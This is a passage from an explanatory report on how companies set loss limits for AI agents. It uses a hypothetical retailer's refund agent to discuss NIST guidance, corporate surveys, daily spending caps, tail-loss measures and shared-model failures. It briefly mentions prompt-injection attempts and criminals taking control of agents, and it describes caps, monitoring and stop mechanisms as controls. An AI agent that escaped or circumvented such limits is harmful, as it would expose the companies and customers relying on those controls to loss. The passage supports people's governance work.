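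### The revision and NIST's work on agents

NIST is revising the framework, but the web edition of its section on risk tolerance, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), still has the original wording. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the framework's website. Those edits would affect outcomes such as Govern 3, on workforce diversity, but not how an organization sets its risk tolerance. NIST will update the Playbook once the revision is finished.

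In February 2026, NIST began a separate initiative on agents. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it will support industry standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how systems establish which agent is making a request and what it may do. This work could make limits easier to enforce, but it does not help the board choose them. For example, the retailer's payment system can apply a shared daily total to ten copies of the refund agent only if it recognizes all ten.

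NIST's more recent documents say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to do so, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. One such document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, which may also apply to deployers. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that need further work. The retailer therefore should not assume that its vendor will switch off a misbehaving agent, and has to settle in the contract who will do so.

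*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft on technology risk in general, addresses the board's problem more directly. It explains how to combine risks from individual systems, including AI, into a picture of the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express such risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks. The retailer's directors could then compare the risk from the refund agent with, say, the risk of theft from warehouses. NIST is taking comments on the draft until December 7, 2026.

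None of these documents is a profile of the framework written for agents, though NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published its own 67-page profile for agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). A company that adopts it is following academic advice, not a NIST standard.

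### A stress test with simulated managers

When NIST published the framework, it left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future work. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined part of this question by asking whether people at different levels of a company could turn the framework's language into decisions that matter. They imagined two consumer-lending systems, a conventional machine-learning model that scores the risk of a loan and a "copilot" built on a language model that helps underwriters assess loan applications.

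GPT-5.5, a language model, played an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner in place of real managers. In each role it received the framework and one of three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, or a drift in working practices that left staff relying too heavily on the system. It gave five answers for each of 24 combinations, 120 in all. A language model then scored every answer against a fixed rubric.

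The rubric distinguished governance value from risk reduction. An answer showed governance value if the work it described would help the company notice a problem, assign responsibility, make a decision or correct something. Policies, dashboards and committees did not count on their own. An answer got credit for risk reduction only if it also gave a concrete way the work would make harm less likely or less severe.

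All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable tasks, but only 57 received full credit for governance value and 22 for risk reduction. The enterprise executive earned full governance credit in all 30 answers, the line executive in 18, the middle manager in 6 and the system owner in 3. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this difference to authority rather than better reasoning. Executives can stop a system or accept a loss, while the people who run it may notice a problem first but lack the power to act.

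The type of system mattered too:

| Answers receiving full credit, out of 60 | Loan-scoring model | Underwriting copilot |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fits the system | 60 | 33 |
| Governance value | 27 | 30 |
| Risk reduction | 17 | 5 |

The loan-scoring model has thresholds and validation results that a company can monitor and adjust. It is harder to say what to correct with the copilot, because much of its risk comes from how underwriters use it. Answers earned full credit for risk reduction only when the framework fully fitted the system, but a full fit did not guarantee that credit. In the copilot's overreliance case, 16 of 20 answers had a full fit, 7 showed governance value and none showed risk reduction. The simulated managers saw that staff relied on the copilot too much, but they did not describe a convincing way to stop it.

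These results are weak evidence of how often real companies succeed. Simons and Broniatowski were not trying to predict how people would behave, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated their scoring. They consider the test conservative because the simulated managers knew unusually well who could decide what. That knowledge was an advantage, but each simulated manager wrote only one answer, while a real middle manager can also call an executive, argue and try again the next week. The rubric treated risk reduction as a further step beyond governance value, so risk reduction could not have been the more common of the two, and only the size of the difference is informative. Every simulated manager had the framework, so the test cannot show whether it helped or hurt.

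The finding about authority is still believable, because a head of customer service who cannot lower the refund agent's cap without waiting for an engineer is in much the same position as the simulated system owner. The finding about fit is harder to apply to agents, since neither lending system acts on its own. The refund agent has some of the loan-scoring model's advantages, because the retailer can adjust its caps and daily total, but those controls do nothing about wrongful refusals.

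Simons and Broniatowski suggest that anyone warning senior staff has to answer two questions, "so what, and now what?" Suppose the engineer who runs the refund agent reports that attempted prompt injections have risen to 200 a week. An executive without technical training cannot tell whether that is serious. The engineer could instead report that mistaken payments will pass the monthly ceiling by Thursday, and that the executive can either have clerks approve every refund or accept a larger loss. The engineer can write that report only if the company's leaders have already set a ceiling.

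## What do surveys show about how companies set these limits?

Surveys give some idea of how many companies have set such ceilings, but none of those below recorded how high the ceilings were. Most come from technology firms and consultancies, which ask executives or directors to describe their own organizations. The results can look contradictory. In one survey, 98 percent of executives said their organization had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. In another, 6 percent of respondents said their board had established metrics for management's reports on AI.

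### Pressing ahead within "agreed risk limits"

The most relevant figures come from IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), a survey of employers in Europe and the Middle East. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees between September 14 and 24, 2026 (Nordqvist, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, 2026). When companies want to deploy AI faster than their governance is ready for, 33 percent wait until governance is ready, while 56 percent "continue within agreed risk limits while governance adapts".

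Executives who chose this answer could have had almost anything in mind, from a hard cap in the payment software to a sentence in a policy, so it doesn't establish that most large companies have firm risk limits. Only 37 percent of the respondents had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk that gaps in their AI governance create. Even if all of those companies press ahead, at least 19 percent of the whole sample, or about a third of those pressing ahead, do so within "agreed" limits but without such a figure. A company can still cap its refund agent without this figure, but its board then approves the cap without an estimate of what the gaps might cost.

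Many respondents may also have been thinking of other kinds of AI, since only 35 percent said they had agents in production. Still, 75 percent expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027, and just 37 percent said their governance was designed to scale with agents. Most companies do govern agents differently from generative AI tools, with 54 percent using a separate framework and another 38 percent using the same framework with additional controls.

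American leaders seem more cautious in EY's *C-suites Prioritize AI Trust and Data Control Over Deployment Speed* (2026), which reports that they willingly accept slower rollouts to govern autonomous systems. This doesn't necessarily contradict IBM's result. For example, a retailer that launches its refund agent in one region instead of ten has both pressed ahead within a limit and accepted a slower rollout.

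IBM also asked about incidents, including agent failures, data exposure, bad AI-driven decisions and security breaches. Eight in ten executives said at least one had reached their board or senior executives in the past year, and 40 percent of those organizations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist points out that the others may have retrained staff or fixed the software instead. A company that stops and repairs a faulty refund agent may have no reason to rewrite its policy, but if the same fault recurs, its directors should ask whether the limit was too loose.

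### Who answers when an agent fails

Of the executives surveyed, 98 percent reported board-level responsibility for AI risk, including 26 percent whose boards have a dedicated AI committee. Respondents agreed much less about who answers for the harm an agent causes. Only 17 percent named the most common choice, the chief information officer (CIO) or chief technology officer (CTO).

The figure compares companies with one another, so it doesn't show whether any single company has the accountability gap IBM describes. If one retailer holds its head of customer service responsible for the refund agent and another holds its CTO responsible, both have a clear owner, but their answers would still appear in the survey as a lack of consensus. Finding a gap inside a company would require asking several of its managers separately who is responsible and comparing their answers.

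Some other results suggest confusion within companies. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, in which 37 percent said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,667 senior AI leaders between April and June. In that survey, 73 percent had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, but 61 percent said their organization had clearly defined AI decision rights and applied them consistently. This suggests that at least some companies have decided where they need human oversight but haven't reliably settled who is responsible for it.

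Finance chiefs describe another arrangement. In Deloitte's *2Q 2026 CFO Signals Survey* (2026), 33 percent said the chief information security officer owns AI governance, and 19 percent said they had the greatest responsibility for it themselves. Only 4.5 percent named the board or its audit committee, and 0.5 percent named the chief risk officer. This is compatible with IBM's 98 percent, because a board can be responsible for overseeing AI risk while an executive runs AI governance. But it makes the 98 percent much less informative, because nearly every board is already responsible for overseeing major risks, and adding AI to the list may not change how an agent runs.

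Responsibility is also unsettled between companies and their suppliers. When IBM asked executives who should be legally liable if an AI system causes significant harm, 20 percent wanted the deployer and vendor to share liability proportionally, 14 percent would put it on the vendor, and 19 percent wanted a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist. Fifty-four percent acknowledged gaps in how their governance covers AI from vendors and partners, and only 21 percent continuously monitor the risk from outside suppliers' AI. Without such monitoring, a retailer that rents its agent's model could miss a change by the developer until the agent starts mishandling refunds.

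### What counts as an incident

The most specific figures on failures come from an earlier survey by IBM (2026), which worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to question 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories between January and April. In the previous year, their organizations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents, which IBM defines as unintended or harmful occurrences that required human correction. Respondents classed 17 percent of incidents, or about nine a year, as high severity, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. Of these, 37 percent led to data exposure or a security breach and 33 percent caused cascading system failures.

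The average of 54 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents the companies had. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), the full report on the survey, reports that companies expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, a 38 percent increase. That implies they have about 1,200 now, or roughly one incident a year for every 22 agents.

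The institute also assumes that each agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a day. At only 100 a day, 1,200 agents would make about 44 million decisions a year, so 54 incidents would be about one for every 800,000 decisions. That rate would be extraordinarily low if companies were counting every mistake. The hypothetical retailer's refund agent alone, with an error rate of 0.8 percent, would make 160 mistaken payments a month. The executives were probably counting only events serious enough for someone to notice, record and report, so the 54 incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents make mistakes.

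These figures also cannot be used to estimate losses, because IBM measures severity by time. Suppose the refund agent sends 50,000 dollars to a fraud ring in ten minutes before someone switches it off. Under IBM's definition, that incident is not high severity, but a harmless scheduling fault that takes an afternoon to fix is.

Seventy percent of the executives also said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. An agent that IT doesn't know about is unlikely to appear in its incident count. Two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Eighty percent reported that their chief executive had ordered an AI-driven transformation, but only 11 percent felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected to deploy within a year.

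### Do embedded controls mean 25 percent fewer incidents?

In the same press release, IBM states that organizations that build control into their AI systems have 25 percent fewer incidents, apparently compared with those that rely on manual governance. The survey doesn't show that adding such controls would cut a company's own incidents by a quarter.

IBM does not explain in its release whether the 25 percent refers to incidents per company or per agent, and the figure does not appear in the text of the full report. The institute found that organizations with what it calls "orchestrated control" deploy 16 times as many agents as those with manual governance. If both comparisons describe the same companies, a per-company figure would mean that the better-controlled organizations have about one-twentieth as many incidents per agent, while a per-agent figure would mean that they have about 12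 times as many incidents in total.

The IBM Institute for Business Value measured governance by seven features, including ownership, access controls, activity monitoring, override mechanisms and rollback procedures. It combined them into a score for each organization using structural equation modelling, a statistical method that uses several qualities people can report to infer one that nobody can observe directly. The score does not show what would happen if a low-scoring organization added the missing controls. The institute cautions that the relationships in its report are associations, not proof of direct causality.

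Companies that embed controls probably differ from the others in several ways. They may have better engineers, newer software or more experience with agents, or they may have started with easier tasks, and any of these could reduce incidents. The same executive also described both the company's controls and its incidents, so an executive who was proud of the controls may have remembered fewer failures.

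Another difficulty is that IBM counts only incidents that required human correction. If the retailer's software automatically cancels a duplicate refund, the mistake isn't counted. The control is useful, but the agent is making just as many mistakes as before. Monitoring can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because a company that watches its agents closely will detect more incidents than one that barely monitors them. The true benefit of embedded controls could therefore be larger than 25 percent.

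The retailer could get better evidence by randomly assigning its own claims to two versions of the agent, one with the new control and one without, and having clerks check a sample of payments from each. Because the clerks would use the same definition of a mistake for both groups, the difference between the groups would be a fair estimate of the control's effect. Until somebody runs such a test, there is good reason to think that a spending cap in software limits losses, but not enough evidence to use the 25 percent figure in a forecast.

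### What directors report

Directors are less confident than IBM's 98 percent might suggest. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, published in September, polled about 600 directors of American public companies. When asked to select up to three collective skills their board needed to improve for its oversight to work better, 71 percent of the 594 who answered included AI.

The 71 percent figure shows that AI is a common priority, but it does not measure how much directors know about AI. A competent board might still select AI because the technology changes quickly. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), an August guide that uses the same survey, describes the figure as the share of directors who call AI the capability "most in need of strengthening". Directors did not rank their choices, so the figure cannot show that they considered AI the greatest need.

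The guide also reports that only 18 percent of directors said they receive good or excellent metrics linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance. For information about AI investments and returns, the figure was 25 percent. A director who receives poor metrics may approve a monthly ceiling on mistaken refunds and never learn whether the agent stayed below it.

An earlier survey suggests that few boards had specified what management should report to them about AI. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), 62 percent of the 146 respondents said their board had set aside time for a full discussion of AI, and 49 percent said it had assessed the risks. Only 23 percent said their board had audited where the company was using AI, and 6 percent said it had established metrics for management reporting.

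That 6 percent is nine people. Even if the 146 were a random sample of directors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 11 percent. Some boards may also receive useful metrics that managers devised unprompted, so their directors could truthfully leave that item unticked. Still, the order of the answers is believable, because a board can discuss AI in an hour of a meeting, but to choose a metric it has to decide what would worry it.

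The public results of the survey's successor, NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), don't show whether things have improved. The new survey covers strategy execution, risk and human capital, and had 192 respondents, 92 percent of them independent directors (NACD, 2026). Its public summary on risk mentions a gap between how boards discuss risk and the information they need, but gives no new figure for AI metrics. NACD reserves the detailed results for members.

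### Why the figures seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between surveys comes from differences in what they asked. In PwC's global survey of chief executives, 51 percent of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk, according to PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026). Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, and 21 percent said they had a mature governance model for agents, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*.

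| What respondents reported | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal responsibility for AI risk at board level | Executives, Europe and Middle East | 98% | IBM, October 2026 |
| A definition of where human oversight is non-negotiable | Senior AI leaders, global | 73% | IBM, November 2026 |
| A formal approach to AI risk | Chief executives, global | 51% | PwC, April 2026 |
| A board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from governance gaps | Executives, Europe and Middle East | 37% | IBM, October 2026 |
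| A mature governance model for agents | Business and IT leaders, 24 countries | 21% | Deloitte, via GRC Report |
| Good or excellent metrics linking AI outcomes, risks and performance | Directors, United States | 18% | PwC, August 2026 |
| Complete preparedness for the expected number of agents | Technology executives, global | 11% | IBM, June 2026 |
| Board-established metrics for management reporting | Mostly directors, United States | 6% | NACD, 2025 |

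The shares tend to fall as the questions move from assigning responsibility to producing something a board could check. A company can assign AI risk to its board in one resolution, but it needs data, staff and some agreement about what counts as a loss before it can produce a figure. A company could therefore truthfully give the favourable answer in the first row and unfavourable answers in all the others.

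Small differences in wording also matter. IBM found that 26 percent of organizations had a board-level AI committee, whereas 6 percent of NACD's respondents said their board had established a technology committee to oversee AI. A board that assigned AI to an existing technology committee might not count as having established one. PwC reports that 17 percent of S&P 500 companies have a technology committee of some kind.

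Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. Executives tend to know which controls exist but may overrate the ones they built, while directors see only what managers bring them. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41 percent of executives rated their boards as good or excellent. Executives who regularly attend board meetings view their boards much more favourably than those who don't, according to Cooley's *Board Effectiveness Requires Shared Accountability With Management*. Those who attend may know the directors' work better or be less willing to criticize people they meet every quarter.

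Region probably explains less of the difference between 6 and 37 percent. British and Irish technology leaders gave answers close to the global ones in IBM's June survey. Thirteen percent felt fully prepared, compared with 11 percent globally, and 75 percent reported a mandate from the chief executive, compared with 80 percent, according to IBM's *AI Investment in UKI is set to surge 67% by 2028* (2026). Those gaps are too small to account for the difference. But this comparison comes from one survey of one kind of executive, and American directors may still differ from European ones.

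Company size can make a larger difference. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 90 percent of respondents from companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion said they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70 percent at larger companies. A firm with 40 employees can learn little about its peers from these findings, since IBM's October survey excluded employers with fewer than 1,000 employees.

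Nearly all the sponsors also have something to sell. IBM sells AI and consulting, and PwC, Deloitte and EY advise companies on governance. They have a reason to ask questions that reveal a lack of governance and to put the most worrying answer in the headline. IBM also benefits if customers believe that good controls let them deploy many more agents, as its 16-fold comparison suggests. The figures can still be accurate, and the 98 percent figure does little to promote more governance, but readers should check what question each percentage answers before using it.

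### The limits themselves

None of these surveys reports the size of the limits companies set. A survey could include questions about how much money an agent may pay out in a day, how many records it may change, or how many customers it may affect before something stops it. It could also cover what share of a company's agents have any such limit. Without this information, a board cannot compare its own limit with those of similar companies.

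The surveys also do not show whether limits ever stop an agent from doing something it would otherwise have done. The retailer's agent pays out about 40,000 dollars in refunds on an average day. With a daily limit of 500,000 dollars, refunds would have to rise more than twelvefold before payments stopped, so a fraud ring could take several times the usual daily total without triggering the limit. An executive at that retailer could still truthfully tell IBM that the company continues within agreed risk limits, as could an executive at a company whose agent stops at 60,000 dollars a day.

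A limit that the agent never reaches may still be useful, because it may exist for a rare disaster. To judge a limit, a researcher would need to know how often the agent reached it, how quickly the agent then stopped, and how often a manager raised the limit instead. Someone would also have to test the stop, since a limit that has never taken effect may not work. In *The AI Security Gap*, ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, suggests judging readiness in a similar way, by whether an organization can quickly answer who may halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast.

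Public documents rarely contain this information. A report by the AI Company Data Initiative (AICDI) found references to policies and committees more often than evidence of working controls, escalation routes or monitoring, according to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*. Companies have some good reasons not to publish their limits. For example, a criminal who knows that the refund agent stops at $60,000 a day can plan to take $15,000. An auditor or industry body could avoid this problem by collecting limits, stop records and losses in confidence and publishing only the ranges.

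## How can a loss limit for an agent be calculated?

A company that cannot look up its rivals' limits has to work out its own, and banking offers a starting point. A bank estimates the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt this formula to AI agents. Both work at the Federal Reserve, though the views are their own. Their version is:

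expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of a harmful action rises with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a 0.4 percent chance of causing harm, a 12-step task has a 4.7 percent chance of at least one harmful action. Severity is the harm that remains after the company recovers what it can, which depends on whether someone notices in time and can still repair the damage. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call the blast radius, is how much the action can affect, such as the number of accounts or payments.

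### Ordinary errors and a rare fault

Suppose the retailer's refund agent pays the wrong person 0.5 percent of the time, and the retailer recovers none of that money. The average refund is 60 dollars, so the expected loss is 30 cents per refund. At 20,000 refunds a month, that comes to 6,000 dollars a month, or 72,000 dollars a year.

A rarer failure could cost much more. If a bad model update made the agent approve every claim at the 500-dollar maximum, and nobody stopped it for two days, about 1,333 refunds would go out, at a cost of about 667,000 dollars. If a fault like this happened once every two years on average, its expected cost would be about 333,000 dollars a year, more than four times the cost of the ordinary errors.

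Adding the two gives an expected loss of 405,000 dollars a year. The retailer can use that figure to decide whether the agent is worth having, because over many years the savings have to exceed it. The loss in any single year can be far from that average, however. Most years have no fault and a loss of about 72,000 dollars, while a year with one fault costs about 739,000. A rare loss far above the average, like the second, is called a tail loss.

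Multiplying averages can also understate the expected loss, because an attack tends to worsen all three factors at once. A criminal who gets control of an agent makes harmful actions more likely, tries to avoid detection, and looks for more accounts to reach. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions, 3 percent of which came under attack. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of 838 dollars a session, but the true average was 1,775 dollars. Attacks accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration, so the retailer should not copy these amounts. It can avoid understating the loss by estimating the cost of an attack as a separate scenario, as with the two-day fault.

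### What a daily cap does

The retailer may have little idea how often such a fault will happen, but it can still limit the damage. With a daily cap of 60,000 dollars, the faulty agent stops after 120 refunds of 500 dollars each, a little over four hours into the day. If payments restart automatically at midnight and nobody has noticed the fault, the retailer loses another 60,000 dollars the next day, for a total of 120,000 dollars.

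That ceiling is the same whether the fault happens once every two years or twice a year. It also holds if the fault makes the agent send refunds that nobody claimed, which could cost well over 667,000 dollars without a cap. An exposure cap is therefore unusually valuable when a company knows little about how its agent fails. The expected cost of the fault still depends on how often it happens. If it happens once every two years, the cap reduces the expected cost from 333,000 dollars a year to 60,000.

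If the retailer sets the cap too low, it will block legitimate refunds. These normally come to about 40,000 dollars a day, so a cap at that level would cut off payments on roughly half of all days. The cap therefore has to be at least the total for a busy day of legitimate refunds. A cap of 60,000 dollars leaves room for refunds to rise by half, which may be enough in June but not after Christmas.

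Faster detection works like a lower cap. The most the agent can lose in a fault is:

largest loss = daily cap × number of days until someone stops the agent

If staff find the fault within one day instead of two, the loss falls from 120,000 dollars to 60,000. The retailer would have to lower the cap to 30,000 dollars to get the same reduction from the cap alone, and that is less than the agent pays out on a normal day. The cap can also speed up detection. If payments stop at four in the morning and resume only after a manager has looked at the latest cases, she will probably see a long run of 500-dollar refunds and leave the agent off.

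A daily cap does little to limit small losses that recur every day. A fraud ring that takes 15,000 dollars a day would never trigger the cap and would have 450,000 dollars after 30 days, so the retailer still needs to check a sample of paid claims.

The cap also has to limit dollars and be checked before each payment. *Token Budgets* (2026) compares ways of limiting what agents spend on calls to language models. Some common software limits the number of calls, which puts no fixed ceiling on dollars. Other software tracks dollars but checks the total only after each call, so one call can still exceed the budget. For the refund agent, a cap of 1,000 refunds a day would permit payments of up to 500,000 dollars. Checking the total after each payment would let through one extra refund. That matters little at 500 dollars, but for an agent that pays suppliers, a single extra payment could be the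 whole loss.

Even a well-designed cap may not work. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which presents software for limiting agents' spending, describes a flaw in how the software enforced its limits. An operator could not have seen the flaw, because everything open to inspection looked correct. Asking which test would fail if the enforcement were deleted would have exposed it. The retailer's engineers can check their own cap by removing it from a copy of the system and seeing whether any of their tests fail.

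### Measuring the tail

A board needs a way to measure tail loss before it can decide how much to accept. One measure is value at risk, the threshold that losses exceed in only a stated share of periods. Another is expected shortfall, the average loss in those periods.

The refund agent shows how much the choice of measure can matter. A fault that occurs once in two years affects about one month in 24, or 4.2 percent of months. If every other month costs 6,000 dollars, value at risk at the 95 percent level is also 6,000 dollars, because losses are higher in fewer than 5 percent of months. Expected shortfall is about 561,000 dollars, because most of the worst 5 percent of months contain the fault. Adding the daily cap reduces expected shortfall to about 106,000 dollars but does not change value at risk, so a board that saw only value at risk would conclude that the cap had no effect.

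The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses. Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that the older measure left out losses with less than a 1 percent chance of occurring, so banks had an incentive to hold positions that were usually safe but could lose a lot in rare conditions. A manager with a value-at-risk limit on her agents would have a similar incentive.

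A loss exceedance curve plots the size of a loss on the horizontal axis and the chance of losing more than that in a year on the vertical axis. Analysts usually build the curve by simulating many years of losses. Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve* describes the procedure, which ranks the simulated losses from largest to smallest and divides each rank by the number of years to get the probability. In a simulation of 10,000 years, the largest loss is therefore plotted at 0.01 percent.

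The refund agent is simple enough to do without a simulation. If faults strike independently and once in two years on average, the curve has these points:

| Faults in the year | Chance of at least this many | Year's loss without a cap | Year's loss with a 60,000-dollar daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $72,000 | $72,000 |
| 1 | 39% | $739,000 | $192,000 |
| 2 | 9% | $1.41 million | $312,000 |
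| 3 | 1.4% | $2.07 million | $432,000 |

The board can state its tolerance in the same form and calculate a cap from it. Suppose it will accept at most a 10 percent chance of losing more than 250,000 dollars in a year, and at most a 1 percent chance of losing more than 500,000. The chance of at least one fault in a year is above 10 percent, so a year with one fault must cost no more than 250,000 dollars. Such a year costs 72,000 dollars plus two days at the cap, so the cap can be no higher than 89,000 dollars. The chance of three or more faults is above 1 percent, so a year with three faults must cost no more than 500,000 dollars. That year costs 72,000 dollars plus six days at the cap, which lowers the maximum cap to about 71,000. The retailer can therefore choose any cap between the legitimate total for a busy day and 71,000 dollars, such as 60,000.

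After Christmas, legitimate refunds might reach 80,000 dollars a day, and no cap would satisfy both the customers and the board. The retailer could ask the board to accept more risk for a few weeks, or it could assign extra staff to check payments. If the extra staff could find a fault within one day, the highest acceptable cap would rise to about 142,000 dollars.

The highest acceptable cap depends heavily on how often faults happen. If they happen once a year instead of once every two years, the cap with two-day detection drops to about 44,000 dollars, barely above a normal day's refunds. The cap limits the loss from each fault even if the board doesn't know how often faults happen. But the board needs an estimate of that frequency to know how many such losses to expect, and there is often little evidence about an agent's failure rate.

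### A formal appetite statement

Money is only part of what the retailer's board cares about. Nagaraj and Lee offer a way to write down a whole risk appetite mathematically, which they call an acceptance set. It is the collection of all the patterns of harm that the organization is willing to live with. An agent is acceptable only if its remaining harm, after all controls, meets every condition. In their main example, the conditions are:

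- expected shortfall of financial loss ≤ the money budget
- expected shortfall of data exposure ≤ the data budget
- expected shortfall of compliance breaches ≤ the compliance budget
- probability of an irreversible catastrophe ≤ a very small number

A different part of the company would manage each budget, such as the finance department for money and the privacy office for data. Only an enterprise-wide committee or the board could allow more data exposure in exchange for smaller financial losses. Neither could trade away the last condition. If the company instead assigned a huge penalty to a catastrophe, a large enough profit from the agent could still justify the risk. The refund agent, for example, might be absolutely prohibited from reading card numbers or changing the bank account where a customer receives money.

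The choice between value at risk and expected shortfall can affect whether a company approves an agent. In a simulation, Nagaraj and Lee set a loss budget of 2,500 dollars a session and gradually added human review and ways of reversing mistakes. Value at risk eventually fell below the budget, so a company using it would have approved the agent. Expected shortfall never did, because the simulation included rare transfers of around 80,000 dollars that nobody could reverse. *CENTRY* (2026) also proposes a risk budget, with a limit for each component of an AI system, but it defines risk as expected harm, which is an average, so an agent could meet the budget and still be capable of a ruinous loss.

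The acceptance set also lets a company calculate the price of tightening each budget, meaning the extra cost of controls. Under simplifying assumptions, including that each extra unit of a control removes the same fraction of the remaining harm, the amount of control a budget requires is:

amount of control = (1 ÷ effectiveness) × ln(tail harm without controls ÷ budget)

Halving the budget therefore costs the same amount each time. If it costs $10,000 a year to reduce the tail of data exposure from 100 records to 50, it costs another $10,000 a year to go from 50 to 25, so the price per record doubles. A board could use this to see where stricter limits are cheap. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, slightly tightening the rule against catastrophes cost nothing, because the money budget already required enough prevention to satisfy the stricter rule.

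This states risk appetite more clearly than the adjectives most organizations publish. But the board still has to choose every budget, and the retailer would have to measure how well each control works before it could trust the prices.

### Harm without a price

Nagaraj and Lee keep the budgets separate because they see no defensible exchange rate between a dollar and an exposed customer record. But companies trade the two off anyway. A retailer that spends $10,000 to protect 50 records, but refuses to spend $20,000, has put a rough price on a record. Separate budgets do not remove that judgement, but they require the board to make it, whereas with a single dollar total an analyst can make it in a spreadsheet without the board noticing.

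Money is a particularly bad unit when someone else suffers the harm. If the agent reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the retailer might pay only a small settlement. A hospital whose agent orders the wrong dose might pay compensation, but few directors would say they had accepted the injury because the sum was within budget. Reputational damage does cost the company sales, but the amount depends on how the public reacts, so two identical mistakes can lead to very different losses.

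A company can still limit these harms in their natural units, without putting a price on them. The retailer could let the agent open no more than 50 customer records an hour, which would restrict a leak just as the daily cap restricts a loss.

Many organizations instead multiply 1-to-5 scores for likelihood and impact, as the British toolkit does. This resembles the expected-harm formula, but the resulting grid, called a risk matrix, loses most of the information in that formula. Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can even rank the smaller of two risks higher.

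Suppose each point of likelihood covers 20 percentage points, and each point of impact covers 200,000 dollars. A 41 percent chance of losing 410,000 dollars scores 3 on both, which multiply to 9. A 39 percent chance of losing 790,000 dollars scores 2 and 4, which multiply to 8. The second risk ranks lower, even though its expected loss is about 308,000 dollars and the first's is about 168,000. Redrawing the grid would not solve the problem. As Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains, risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, which the straight edges of the cells cannot match.

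Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent failures tend to be small and rare ones large. Agents often fail this way, making many small errors and an occasional disastrous one. A matrix also doesn't help an organization decide how large a cap should be. On the same scale, lowering the refund agent's daily cap from 90,000 dollars to 60,000 would leave the two-day fault's impact score at 1, even though the lower cap would reduce the loss by up to 60,000 dollars. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously rather than abolishing them. The retailer could reasonably use one to decide which proposals to examine first, as long as somebody then estimates the losses in dollars.

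### Many agents with one model

An organization with many small, separate risks can usually expect most of them to cause no loss at any one time. Suppose the retailer divides its refunds equally among ten agents. If each agent has an independent fault once in two years, the chance that all ten fail in a given month is about one in 63 trillion. If the fault is in a model they all share, they fail together in one month out of 24. The expected loss is 333,000 dollars a year in both cases, but only the shared fault is likely to produce a single loss of 667,000 dollars.

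Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this. As a group of agents grows, their independent errors average out, but the loss from a shared fault does not shrink. In one of their simulations, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover a loss at the 99 percent level. The reserve per agent fell to $153 in a group of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when the 256 agents shared a model. These amounts are again illustrative and depend on how strongly the simulation correlates the agents' failures.

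The retailer should therefore apply one daily cap to all its agents combined, and should not lower its estimate of tail loss just because it has ten agents instead of one.

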